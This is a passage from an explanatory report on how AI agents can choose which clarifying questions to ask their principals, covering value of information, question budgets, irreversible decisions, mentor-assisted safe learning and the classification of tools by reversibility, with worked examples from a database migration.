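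The other test used 48 programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and APPS. Each question was a test case. The answerer either confirmed or rejected a stated result, or supplied the correct output for a given input. After four questions, the model's programs were correct more often if EIG had selected the test cases. Asking for an output worked better than asking for a yes or no, as the theory predicts, though it would be more work for a person. The answers in this test came from running a correct program rather than from a person. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people give wrong answers or say "I don't know", but they leave this out of their model.

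### When knowing the solution does not settle the answer

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that each solution implies one answer. It also keeps a sample of equally weighted possibilities, but the language model assigns a probability to each reply under each possibility. The expected information gain is then the entropy of the reply minus the average entropy it would have if the agent knew which possibility was true.

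In one example, a player has to identify a man born in the twentieth century. The reply to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the player knew who the man was, so the question's expected information gain (EIG) is 0.80 bits. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain if the player knew who he was, so the EIG is only 0.01 bits. A method that scored questions only by the uncertainty of their replies would rate these two about equally. An agent makes the same mistake when it asks a principal about something the principal has no settled view on.

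The researchers ran the full game of 20 Questions with six models and three sets of 100 targets. A separate language model answered the questions. The table shows the percentage of games in which GPT-4o had the right target at the end.

| How the player chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a question when prompted | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Reasons first, then writes a question | 62 | 63 | 49 |
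| Takes the most even split of its sample | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| Writes several questions and picks one by its own judgement | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

Across all setups, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over plain prompting. The methods in the last two rows generate possibilities and candidate questions in the same way, so the gap between them comes from how they choose a question. The model could write good questions, but it was much worse at recognising which was best.

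In a second experiment, closer to an agent's work, the model asked five multiple-choice questions about a user's taste in films and then recommended ten films. Another model played each of 200 users and rated the recommendations. BED-LLM did better than plain prompting, but by less than in the game. Its advantage was clearest when the two models came from different families. Choosing the question with the most uncertain reply was no better than plain prompting.

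In both studies the goal was mostly to identify one thing, and every wrong guess counted the same, which suits EIG. The results are good evidence that explicit calculation improved the questions asked by these models, all released by 2024. But neither study compared EIG with VoI on decisions where some mistakes are worse than others.

### The weak point is the probabilities

Both methods avoid using the language model's own probabilities for the solutions. When Kobalczyk and colleagues weighted their candidates by those probabilities, the questions were clearly worse than with equal weights. Choudhury and colleagues found that models put far too much weight on a few possibilities and keep proposing ones that earlier answers have ruled out. Their method therefore prompts the model for varied candidates, checks each against all previous answers and discards those that don't fit. Without these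 corrections, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%.

A language model's probabilities may also be inconsistent with each other. Predicting the answer from a possibility and inferring the possibility from an answer lead to the same result in a proper probability model, but can give different results in a language model. Choudhury and colleagues chose the first method because a model's uncertainty is easier to measure for a short reply than for something like a whole description of someone's taste. When they used the second method, GPT-4o scored 70% on animals.

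That choice makes BED-LLM depend on how well the model predicts replies. Suppose the principal wants the old copy kept. If the model assigns too high a probability to one answer from such a principal, it will misestimate the value of asking the question. If the principal then answers differently, the model may wrongly rule out that they want the copy kept. The method kept its advantage when a different language model gave the answers, which is encouraging, but two language models may be more alike than a language model and a person.

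Equal weights can also leave EIG unable to rank the questions. The database move involves four decisions with two options each, which makes 16 combinations. If the agent treats them all as equally likely, every question splits them eight and eight and has an EIG of 1 bit. With the same crude weights, VoI would be 100 for the recipients, 20 for the time zone, 5 for the old copy and 2 for the date format. It would still pick the right pair because it also accounts for the losses, which differ between decisions.

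### Effort and the chance of a reply

Expected information gain per question is a poor guide when some questions take much longer to answer than others. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) divide the expected information by the expected time to answer. Their system learns to tell positive words from negative ones by asking people to label a single word, to pick and label the most positive or most negative word in a list, or to rank a whole list and mark where the positive words end.

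Crowdworkers took 4.4 seconds to label one word, 6.5 to select from four and 17.3 to rank four. In simulations based on human ratings, reaching 75% accuracy took about 1,310 labels, 468 selections or 191 rankings. At those speeds, the labels would take about 95 minutes, the selections 51 and the rankings 55, so with lists of four, ranking loses its advantage over selection. For selection questions, lists of only three words gave the most information per second.

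A question also provides no information if the person ignores it. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) multiplies a survey question's expected information gain (EIG) by the probability of a reply, estimated from how often people have answered questions with the same number of options. After 100 questions in a simulated survey about seven products, choosing questions by EIG alone gave a squared error of 0.0152, worse than the 0.0130 from choosing them at random. Weighting EIG by the probability of a reply reduced the error to about 0.0118.

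Both corrections work equally well with VoI. If the principal might not answer the question about email recipients, and an unanswered question still counts toward the limit of two, the agent should multiply that question's VoI of 20 by the chance of a reply. If that chance is below 60%, the time zone question is better. The old copy question is also better if the chance is below 30%, so the agent should then leave out the recipients question.

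## Choosing several questions under a fixed budget

An agent that can ask two questions can choose the two with the highest VoI if each answer settles its own decision and reveals nothing about the others. The database move meets this condition. In other tasks, the answers overlap or are useful only together, so the two questions with the highest individual VoI may be a poor pair.

### Questions that overlap and questions that need each other

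Suppose the email to the customers also has to give the time of the outage, and the agent does not know which time zone to use for that either. The company uses one time zone for everything, so the default is wrong in the email exactly when it is wrong for the scheduled jobs. A wrong time in the email would lose 50, in addition to the 40 for the jobs. Asking about either time zone settles both decisions, so each question has a VoI of 0.3 × 90 = 27, which is more than the 20 for the question about the email recipients. But once the agent has asked one time zone question, the other adds nothing, so asking both removes only 27 units of expected loss. Asking one of them and the question about the recipients removes 47. Questions are *redundant* to the extent that the answer to one reduces the value of asking the other.

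Questions are *complementary* when the answer to one makes the other more valuable. Suppose the agent must decide whether to convert the customers' names to a new character encoding. Conversion is right only if the old and new servers use different encodings, and each server independently uses one of two encodings with equal probability. A wrong choice loses 10, so the expected loss is 5. If the principal says only which encoding the old server uses, the new server is still equally likely to match it or not. The expected loss stays at 5, so the answer is worth 0. An answer about only the new server is also worth 0. With both answers, the agent knows whether to convert, so together they are worth 5.

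### Adding one question at a time

*Greedy selection* starts with the question that has the highest VoI, then repeatedly picks the question that would add the most value to those already chosen, until the budget runs out. It handles the overlapping time zone questions correctly because the second adds nothing once the first is chosen.

Greedy selection fails on the encodings. Suppose the only other open decisions are the date format, worth 2, and a file name, worth 1. Greedy selection picks the questions about these and removes 3 units of expected loss, while the two encoding questions would remove 5. If a wrong conversion caused a loss of 10,000, the encoding questions would be worth 5,000 together, and greedy selection would still pick the other two.

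Greedy selection comes with a guarantee if questions have diminishing returns. Let *F(A)* be the value of asking a set of questions *A*. Returns diminish if, for every larger set *B* that contains *A* and every question *q* outside *B*:

F(A ∪ {q}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {q}) − F(B)

Mathematicians call such a function *submodular*. If extra questions also never reduce the value, greedy selection of *k* questions achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best possible value. This is 75% for two questions, 70% for three, and never less than 63%. *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems* (Cohn, 2016) takes this bound from Nemhauser and colleagues (1978). The bound does not cover the encodings, where the second question adds 0 on its own but 5 after the first.

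A similar condition, *adaptive submodularity*, applies when an agent reads each answer before choosing its next question. It holds if the expected gain from a question, given the answers so far, never rises as more answers come in. Golovin and Krause introduced the condition and proved that, when it holds, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the expected value of the best plan. The encodings break this condition too.

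One remedy is to measure progress differently. Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, group the possibilities into decision regions, which may overlap, and choose tests to narrow the remaining possibilities to a single region as quickly as possible. If each region contains the possibilities that one action suits, the agent then knows what to do, even without knowing which possibility is true.

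A simple way to track progress toward that goal is to count the pairs of possibilities that call for different actions. Of the four combinations of the two encodings, two call for conversion and two don't, so there are four such pairs. The first answer leaves one pair and the second leaves none, so the first question now gets credit for three pairs and the second for one. Returns therefore diminish, and greedy selection would ask both. But this count can mislead an agent with only one question left, because the first question gets credit even though its answer alone doesn't settle what to do. The count also ignores the stakes unless the agent weights each pair by the loss from choosing the wrong action.

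With a small budget, the agent may not need greedy selection. If it can ask two questions, four candidates make six possible pairs and 20 make 190, so a program can check every pair. Estimating how the answers depend on each other is harder.

### The price implied by a cap

A cap on questions implies a penalty for each one asked. The four questions in the database move are worth 20, 12, 6 and 2. An agent with a cap of two would ask about the recipients and the time zone. An agent with no cap but a penalty between 6 and 12 per question would ask the same two. A cap of one implies a penalty between 12 and 20.

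This helps when the agent discovers another open decision after making its list. If asking about that decision is worth 9, the new question should not replace the time zone question, which is worth 12. The agent should give up at most 9 to be allowed a third question, because that is what the third question would be worth.

When questions are complementary, a cap on their number can lead to a choice that no fixed penalty per question would produce. Suppose the candidates are the date format question, worth 2, and the two encoding questions, worth 5 together. An agent limited to one question should ask about the date format. With a penalty below 2 per question, it would ask all three. Between 2 and 2.5 it would ask only about the encodings, and above 2.5 it would ask nothing.

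### Asking the principal to choose between plans

An agent can also use a *choice query*, in which it shows the principal several options and asks which is best. A recommender system might show a set of products either to include something the user wants or to learn what to recommend next. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) showed that under very general assumptions the best set to recommend is also the best set to ask about.

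Suppose the agent has three drafts of the email to customers. It assigns probability 0.6 to the principal wanting a short email and 0.4 to the principal wanting a detailed one.

| Draft | Utility if short is wanted | Utility if detailed is wanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, version 1 | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Short, version 2 | 9 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Detailed | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |

The two short drafts have the highest expected utility, but asking the principal to choose between them is useless because version 1 is better in both cases. If the agent offers version 1 and the detailed draft, the expected utility of the principal's choice is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, a gain of 2.8. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) warn in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* that systems that show the options with the highest individual expected utilities generally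 produce poor sets. However, the value of a set has diminishing returns as options are added, so choosing the options greedily comes with the 63% guarantee.

Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) proved in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* that no single question with *k* possible replies has a higher VoI than the best choice query, which asks the principal to choose between *k* decisions. After any question with *k* replies, the agent has an action it would take for each reply. If it instead asks the principal which of those actions is best, the principal's choice is always at least as good as the action the agent would have taken after the original question.

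For the encodings, the agent can therefore ask "Should I convert the names or leave them as they are?" This question is worth 5, as much as both questions about the servers. But it leaves the principal to work out the answer, and the principal may know both encodings without knowing whether the names need converting.

When the agent can ask more than one question, asking the principal to compare individual plans may not be enough. Suppose there are four plans and every order of preference is equally likely. Comparing two plans, then comparing the winner with a third, finds the best plan only 75% of the time, because the fourth plan is never considered. The agent can always find the best plan by asking whether it is among the first two or the last two, and then which of that pair is better. Cohn and colleagues proved that sequences of such questions about sets can match the best sequence of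 any questions with the same number of replies. Cohn cautions that people would struggle to answer them unless each set is a familiar category, such as plans that keep the old server running.

The proof also shows that two yes-or-no questions asked in turn are worth no more than the best single question with four possible replies. Limiting the number of questions therefore restricts an agent much less if each question can offer many options.

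### Planning the whole sequence

Choosing each question for its immediate value can lead to a worse sequence, as the search among 16 files showed. Cohn tested this in a simulated world where an agent could ask which action the user would take in a given location. One method chose the question with the highest VoI, and the other asked about the location where the agent was least sure of the user's answer. The VoI method usually did better over five questions. But in one of four settings for how much future rewards counted, the other method was ahead after the fourth and fifth questions, even though it ignored how each answer would affect the agent's plan.

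A full solution would plan all the questions together. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) does this with a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for planning a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the user's utility function, and the actions include asking questions. Viappiani and Boutilier agree that planning the sequence is generally more effective, but consider it impractical for all but trivial problems. An agent choosing two questions from a few candidates faces a nearly trivial problem, so it can often plan both together.

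### Choosing without trustworthy probabilities

An agent may have no good basis for its probabilities. *Minimax regret* lets it choose by considering only what the principal's preferences could be, without saying how likely each possibility is. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, define it in three steps:

1. The pairwise regret of a plan against an alternative is the most by which the alternative could turn out better.
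2. The maximum regret of a plan is its largest pairwise regret against any alternative.
3. The best plan is the one with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the agent also has to decide how to carry out the database move, and the principal might care most about speed, avoiding downtime, or low spending. The table gives invented utilities for three plans.

| Plan | Speed | No downtime | Low spending | Maximum regret |
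|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move everything at once | 100 | 20 | 70 | 80 |
| Move in stages | 60 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Run both servers for a month | 70 | 100 | 0 | 70 |

Moving in stages has the smallest maximum regret. Its regret is largest if the principal's priority is speed, because moving everything at once would then be better by 40. The *current-solution strategy* asks the principal to compare these two plans. If the principal prefers moving at once, the priority must be speed or low spending. The agent doesn't need to know which, because moving at once is the best plan for both. If the principal prefers stages, the priority must be avoiding downtime, and the agent should run both servers. Either reply reduces the maximum regret to zero.

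*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applied this idea to plans made up of many actions. Its program had only a range of possible values for the reward of each action in each situation, and it asked whether a reward was above a certain level. To choose which reward to ask about, it multiplied the width of each reward's range by how often its own plan or the adversary's plan would collect that reward, then picked the reward with the highest result.

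In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this reduced the maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. The ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. A method that always halved the widest range cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a second test on sharing computing resources between servers, the program asked about only 12% of the possible rewards. A hundred questions would be too many for a database move, but the results are good evidence that an agent can find the right plan without learning most of what the principal wants.

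In the database move, minimax regret leads to the same two questions as VoI. If either mistake about the recipients loses 200, asking about the recipients and the time zone removes 240 of the 254 units of maximum regret. The agent keeps the old copy because the maximum regret of doing so is only 10. The same criterion can guide questions about side effects, including side effects that are hard to undo.

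However, minimax regret ignores how likely each case is. If the chance of a wrong recipient list were one in a thousand, the VoI of asking about it would be 0.2, but an agent using minimax regret would still rank that question first. In the choice between three plans, suppose the agent had good reason to give speed a probability of 0.9 and the other two priorities 0.05 each. Under minimax regret, it would still choose to move in stages, with an expected regret of 37.5, compared with 4 for moving at once.

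It also handles wrong answers badly, because each reply permanently rules out some preferences, including the true ones if the principal makes a mistake. As a compromise, Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, average each plan's possible loss against each alternative, weighted by how probable the different preferences are. They choose the plan whose largest average loss is smallest, and the principal compares it with the alternative that produces that loss. A wrong answer shifts the probabilities but doesn't rule out any preferences. With the probabilities above, this method would recommend moving everything at once, and the principal would compare that with running both servers.

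### One batch or one question at a time

An agent can send all its questions together or wait for each answer before choosing the next. If waiting has no drawbacks, asking in turn is never worse in expectation, because the agent can ignore the earlier answers and ask the same questions it would have sent together. Asking in turn is better when the first answer determines which question to ask next.

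Suppose staff use one of two scheduling tools, and each tool has its own setting with two options. The agent must set up the right tool with the right setting, all the possibilities are equally likely, and any mistake loses 40. Without asking, the agent is right a quarter of the time, so its expected loss is 30. If it asks which tool staff use and then asks about that tool's setting, the expected loss falls to zero. If it has to send both questions together, its best choice is to ask which tool staff use and what one tool's setting should be. Half the time staff use the other tool and the agent has to guess the setting, so the expected loss is 10. Asking in turn therefore reduces the expected loss by 30, compared with 20 for the batch.

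### How language models handle several missing facts

*MT-InfoSeek*, which Huang and colleagues released in August 2026, tests whether language models can collect several missing facts. It has 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, gene regulation, medicine and the game of 20 Questions. Except in the game, a problem consists of some variables, rules that connect them, a few known values and a target to work out. A set of unknown variables is sufficient if learning their values would determine the target, whatever those values turned out to be. The smallest such set is a *minimal sufficient set*. If it contains *k* variables, the problem is *k-underspecified*.

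For example, an animal that can swim might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is enough to tell them apart, so the researchers give this problem a *k* of 3. This is the number of questions needed in the worst case, since a shark can be identified from the answer about gills alone.

In the main tests, the model could ask about one variable per turn for up to 10 turns, or 20 in the game. Because models can guess, the researchers recorded whether the model had collected enough information to determine the answer separately from whether it answered correctly. On an earlier medical benchmark, one model chose the right answer in roughly 60% to 70% of cases without the missing information. Models solved the logic problems when given all the necessary values, so their failures on those problems came from poor questions rather than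 poor reasoning.

The models almost always detected that something was missing. On the logic problems, they answered that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time. But they underestimated how many variables they needed. When two were missing, their estimates were too low more than four times as often as too high, and their accuracy was below 50% whenever two or more were missing. No model identified the exact set of missing variables more than 40% of the time when there were two, or more than 20% when there were three. Telling the models how many variables to choose helped only a little.

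An agent that underestimates what it lacks may stop too early, or use its budget on only half of a complementary pair. The test was harsh in one respect. In the logic, mathematics and gene problems, the program that answered chose truthful replies that kept as many possibilities open as it could, whereas a real principal would usually try to help. When the researchers repeated the gene problems with helpful replies, the share of cases in which four models collected enough information still fell by 25 to 39 percentage points as *k* rose from 1 to 4.

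Models often recovered from a bad first question. In logic problems with at least two missing variables, models that asked an unhelpful first question but a useful second one collected enough information almost as often as when their first question was useful. The gap was within 5 percentage points for 12 of 14 models. But these models had ten turns, whereas one wasted question uses up half of a two-question budget.

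Order mattered in the medical problems, which follow diagnostic guidelines. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a doctor asks about changes in finger colour if the patient's pain is worst in the hand, but about redness if it is worst in the forearm. Models that asked in the wrong order gave fewer correct answers, even if they eventually collected every necessary fact. This is a correlation, and it may be partly because models ask in the right order when they already understand the case.

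In the logic and gene problems, models often collected more of what they needed when they asked the same total number of questions over more turns. But in the simpler mathematics problems, more turns made the results worse, because models that could ask only one question per turn often stopped too early and guessed the answer.

The main tests used models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models had overtaken by the end of 2026. The suite also treats all questions as equally burdensome and has no stakes beyond getting the answer right. The results are evidence about whether models can find missing facts, but not about whether they can tell which facts are worth a principal's time.

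### Disturbing the principal once

A principal may prefer one interruption to several, even if asking questions one at a time would give the agent better information. In the scheduling tools example, asking one at a time gains 10 units over the best batch of two, so it is worth doing only if the second interruption burdens the principal by less than that. The agent could also ask, "Which tool do staff use, and how should I set it?" This gets both answers at once, but a bundled question takes more effort to answer, and a strict budget would count it as two.

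An agent can therefore group questions whose answers don't affect each other and save separate turns for cases where one answer determines the next question. Batching may mean holding a question back, which is risky if work that depends on the answer continues in the meantime. In the database move, the agent should send its questions about the recipients and the time zone together, because neither answer changes what it should ask next and the principal is about to leave.

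## Decisions that are hard to undo

The agent plans to ask about the email recipients and the time zone. It assumes that a wrong time zone would lose 40, which is true only if nobody corrects the mistake. Someone can reset the scheduled jobs tomorrow, but a sent email is permanent. An agent that overlooks this difference may ask the wrong questions.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Most mistakes fall somewhere between fully reversible and fully irreversible. Where they fall depends on the probability *q* that someone notices in time to repair the mistake, the cost *c* of the repair, and the harm *h* that remains afterwards. If *S* is the loss when nobody repairs the mistake, the expected loss from a wrong choice is:

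L = q(c + h) + (1 − q)S

The ratio *L/S* measures how irreversible the decision is. It is close to 0 if repair recovers almost everything, and 1 if repair recovers nothing. The chance of noticing a mistake in time can matter as much as the repair, because a backup does not help if it expires before anyone looks for the missing file.

Irreversibility is separate from the stakes before any repair, *S*. All four combinations occur.

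| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Sending all web traffic to the wrong server, when an alarm sounds within a minute and one command sends it back | Emailing customers' records to a stranger |
| Low stakes | Giving an internal folder the wrong name | Using an unwelcome date format in an email to customers |

The expected loss *L* accounts for both the stakes and irreversibility. An agent that considers only the stakes will give the web traffic as much priority as the customers' records, and one that considers only irreversibility will do the same with the date format.

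### The ranking after repairs

The losses in the database move were supposed to account for anything the principal could still fix. Suppose the agent finds that its loss of 40 for a wrong time zone leaves this out. Staff would notice the error with probability 0.9 and could then reset the jobs, for a total loss of 5. The loss is 40 only if nobody notices. The expected loss from a wrong time zone is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5. Since the default is wrong with probability 0.3, the VoI of asking is 0.3 × 8.5 = 2.55, down from 0.3 × 40 = 12.

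The other figures need no correction. If the agent emails the wrong customers, an apology might cost 10 and leave 190 in harm, so the loss is 200 whether or not anyone notices.

| Open decision | VoI before the correction | VoI after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Email recipients | 20 | 20 |
| Old copy of the database | 6 | 6 |
| Time zone | 12 | 2.55 |
| Date format | 2 | 2 |

The agent should now ask about the recipients and the old copy. These two questions remove 26 of the 30.55 units of expected loss, while the original pair would remove 22.55.

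The question about the old copy is still worth only 6. It moved up because the time zone question lost most of its value, not because deletion is permanent. The agent keeps the copy by default, so its only mistake could be keeping one the principal did not want, and someone can delete that copy tomorrow. If the loss from wrongly keeping it were below 4.25 instead of 10, the time zone question would be back in second place. An agent that allows for repairs in one decision should therefore check that it has allowed for them in all the others.

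The new ranking also depends on how likely staff are to notice the mistake. If that chance were below about 57%, the time zone question would again be worth more than the question about the old copy.

### Keeping an option open

An agent that is unsure about an irreversible action can sometimes put it off. Economists studied this choice in the 1970s, using examples such as whether to develop a wilderness. Development destroys the wilderness for good, while preservation leaves both options open, and people may later learn how much it is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the chance to learn gives preservation an extra value, called its *quasi-option value*, even for someone who is not averse to risk.

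In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) analysed a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions too often.

A two-period version of the database move shows why. Suppose the old server shuts down tonight, so keeping the old copy means renting storage for up to two months. If the principal wants the copy deleted (probability 0.6), each month of storage wastes 400. If the principal wants it kept, deleting it either now or in a month loses 1,000.

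| What the agent does tonight | Expected loss if no answer ever comes | Expected loss if the answer comes in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the copy | 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 | 400 |
| Keeps the copy | 0.6 × 800 = 480 | 0.6 × 400 = 240 |

The agent should delete the copy if no answer will ever come, but keep it if the principal will answer in a month, because it will then waste at most one month's storage. The prospect of an answer reduces the expected loss from keeping the copy by 240, which is the quasi-option value. It doesn't reduce the expected loss from deleting the copy, because an answer is useless once the copy is gone.

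Keeping the copy can be the better choice even if the answer might not arrive. If the answer comes with probability *r*, keeping the copy has an expected loss of 480 − 240*r*, which is less than 400 when *r* is above one third. An agent that ignored the possibility of a reply would delete the copy, which is the error Henry describes.

Asking is also less urgent when the agent can wait. If no answer will come later, asking tonight is worth 400, because it removes the whole expected loss of the best default. If the principal will answer in a month anyway, asking tonight is worth only 240. An irreversible decision that the agent can postpone with little loss may therefore not be worth one of tonight's questions.

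Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth. In the example, a month's delay causes an expected loss of 240, but the answer prevents an expected loss of 400 from deleting without asking, so the agent should wait.

The argument is strongest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to delete a copy. When the choice is how much to commit, the prospect of learning does not always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it does so more widely than economists had recognised, but not for decision-makers who are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

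### Why irreversible decisions should not always come first

An agent that strictly followed the rule "Ask about irreversible things first" would use up its question budget on details, because many irreversible acts are trivial. Every message is irreversible in the sense that the agent cannot change it after sending it, but a wrong date format in an email loses only 4. The rule does have the advantage that an agent can follow it without estimating any probabilities.

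The rule also fails when there is a safe default. In the original database move, it would have led the agent to ask about the old copy instead of the time zone, even though keeping the copy avoids the permanent loss. A preference for reversible actions is more useful for choosing defaults than for choosing questions.

Sometimes delay is irreversible. Suppose the hosting provider offers a discount on a three-year contract until midnight, and the agent has authority to sign. The company needs the contract with probability 0.8. Signing it unnecessarily would lose 300, and missing a discount the company could have used would lose 100. The expected loss is 0.2 × 300 = 60 from signing and 0.8 × 100 = 80 from doing nothing. Letting the offer lapse is as final as signing and has a higher expected loss. If the principal can reply before midnight, asking is worth 60, more than any question in the original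 move. If the reply will come tomorrow, asking is worth nothing, and the agent should sign.

The agent should spend one of its first questions on a decision when every default action, including waiting, risks a large, irreversible loss. It still has to estimate how likely and how large the losses are to identify such decisions.

### Asking a mentor when mistakes are final

An agent that works for someone for years makes many decisions. If some mistakes are irreparable, it cannot learn by trying everything. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied whether such an agent can learn from a mentor without asking all the time.

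In their model, the agent faces a new situation at each of *T* steps. It either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all *T* steps. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

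The paper's first theorem concerns an agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than *T*, so that it asks on a shrinking share of steps as the task gets longer. In the worst case, this agent's expected regret approaches 1, which means it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. Knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find the right action in another, and there are far more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but the risks add up. For example, an agent that guesses in all of 10,000 sections over a million steps will choose wrongly about 500,000 times. If each wrong choice carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4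 in a million.

The theorem holds even under an assumption called *local generalization*, which says that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or it must have a finite VC dimension and the situations must not be too concentrated in a few places. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of decisions the policies in a class can produce. The class in the negative proof has no such limit, because the right action can switch in any number of sections.

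Plaut and colleagues provide an algorithm that works when these conditions hold. It asks on a small random share of steps and gives less weight to policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step, it picks a policy and checks whether the mentor has approved that policy's action in a similar situation. If not, it asks. The weighting limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be.

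As *T* grows, both the regret and the share of steps with a question approach zero, though the total number of questions may still grow. The upper bound on that share falls slowly. Ignoring logarithmic terms, *T* must grow 64-fold to halve the bound if one number is enough to describe a situation, and about four trillion-fold if it takes ten. An agent may do much better than the bound in practice.

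An agent that does nothing useful can easily avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions permanently rule out others. The paper gives the example of a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way to tell which is which. Some earlier guarantees would count an agent that chose wrongly as successful if it then did as well as it could. The new guarantee compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an early mistake counts against the agent for the rest of the run. Under similar assumptions, both the total shortfall in reward and the number of questions grow more slowly than *T*.

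Both guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may learn to be careless. They also apply only over long runs, so they don't help an agent that has one evening to work and can ask only two questions. But the algorithm suggests a way to save questions. If the principal said last month to keep the old copy of a very similar database, the agent can apply that answer tonight and ask about something less familiar.

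### Questions about side effects

A principal may tell an agent what to achieve without telling it what it may change along the way. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) studied this problem in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*. Their agent changes only the features of its surroundings that the principal has explicitly permitted it to change. It can ask about a few of the others, choosing which ones by minimax regret, so it doesn't need to know how likely each answer is.

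Suppose the agent can move the database without side effects, for a utility of 50. Restarting a shared server would raise the utility to 80, deleting old log files to 65, and doing both to 90. The agent does not know whether it is allowed to do either, and it can ask only one question.

| Question | Most the agent could miss if the answer is yes | Most the agent could miss if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
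| May I restart the server? | 90 − 80 = 10 | 65 − 50 = 15 |
| May I delete the logs? | 90 − 65 = 25 | 80 − 50 = 30 |

The agent should ask about the restart, because it then misses at most 15. It should not ask about a side effect, even a permanent one, if no better plan requires it.

Under this approach, the agent is cautious by default and asks questions to find out where it can be less so. That suits an agent whose mistakes would be hard to repair, but it requires a plan that is acceptable without further permission. If every plan has a side effect the principal has not approved, the agent must get permission or stop.

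### Sorting tools by reversibility

To estimate how hard an action would be to repair, an agent needs to know whether it can undo it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (November 2026) proposed five classes of action. R0 covers tool calls that only read information. R1 covers changes the agent can reverse exactly, and R2 covers changes it can compensate for, leaving a limited and acceptable difference. R3 includes destructive operations within a closed system. R4 includes sending content to outsiders, and is the default for any tool the classifier does not recognise.

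R1 requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message does not undo it, because people may already have read it.

The researchers classified 536 tools, putting 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of these ratings matched the original classes, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Some of the disagreement came from unsettled questions, such as whether to assume that an outsider might see a change. The software passed all 738 tests of its rules, but the researchers had derived the expected results from the same rules.

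They also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where their system would have asked for approval. It asks before any call in classes R2 to R4. If the agent has already read data, the system treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their system would have asked before that action in all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have asked in 18. The other 11 all depended on treating visits to web pages as possible leaks.

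In 1,209 ordinary runs, the system would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run, and the simpler rule would have asked 1,895 times. If these approvals counted against a budget of two questions, they would use most of it. The classes help an agent estimate what it can repair, but they don't indicate how likely an action is to be wrong or how much harm it would do. Waghmare and Sufi do not intend the classes to replace judgements of severity.

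In the recovery experiments, restoring a file from a saved copy brought back the original text but erased changes another person had made since. A more careful procedure used the saved copy to undo only the agent's edit. It kept the other person's changes when they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. Removing a database table the agent had created could also delete a row someone else had added, even though the database then looked just as it had before the agent acted. The harm left after a repair may therefore grow the longer a mistake goes unnoticed.

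### Agents that act before checking

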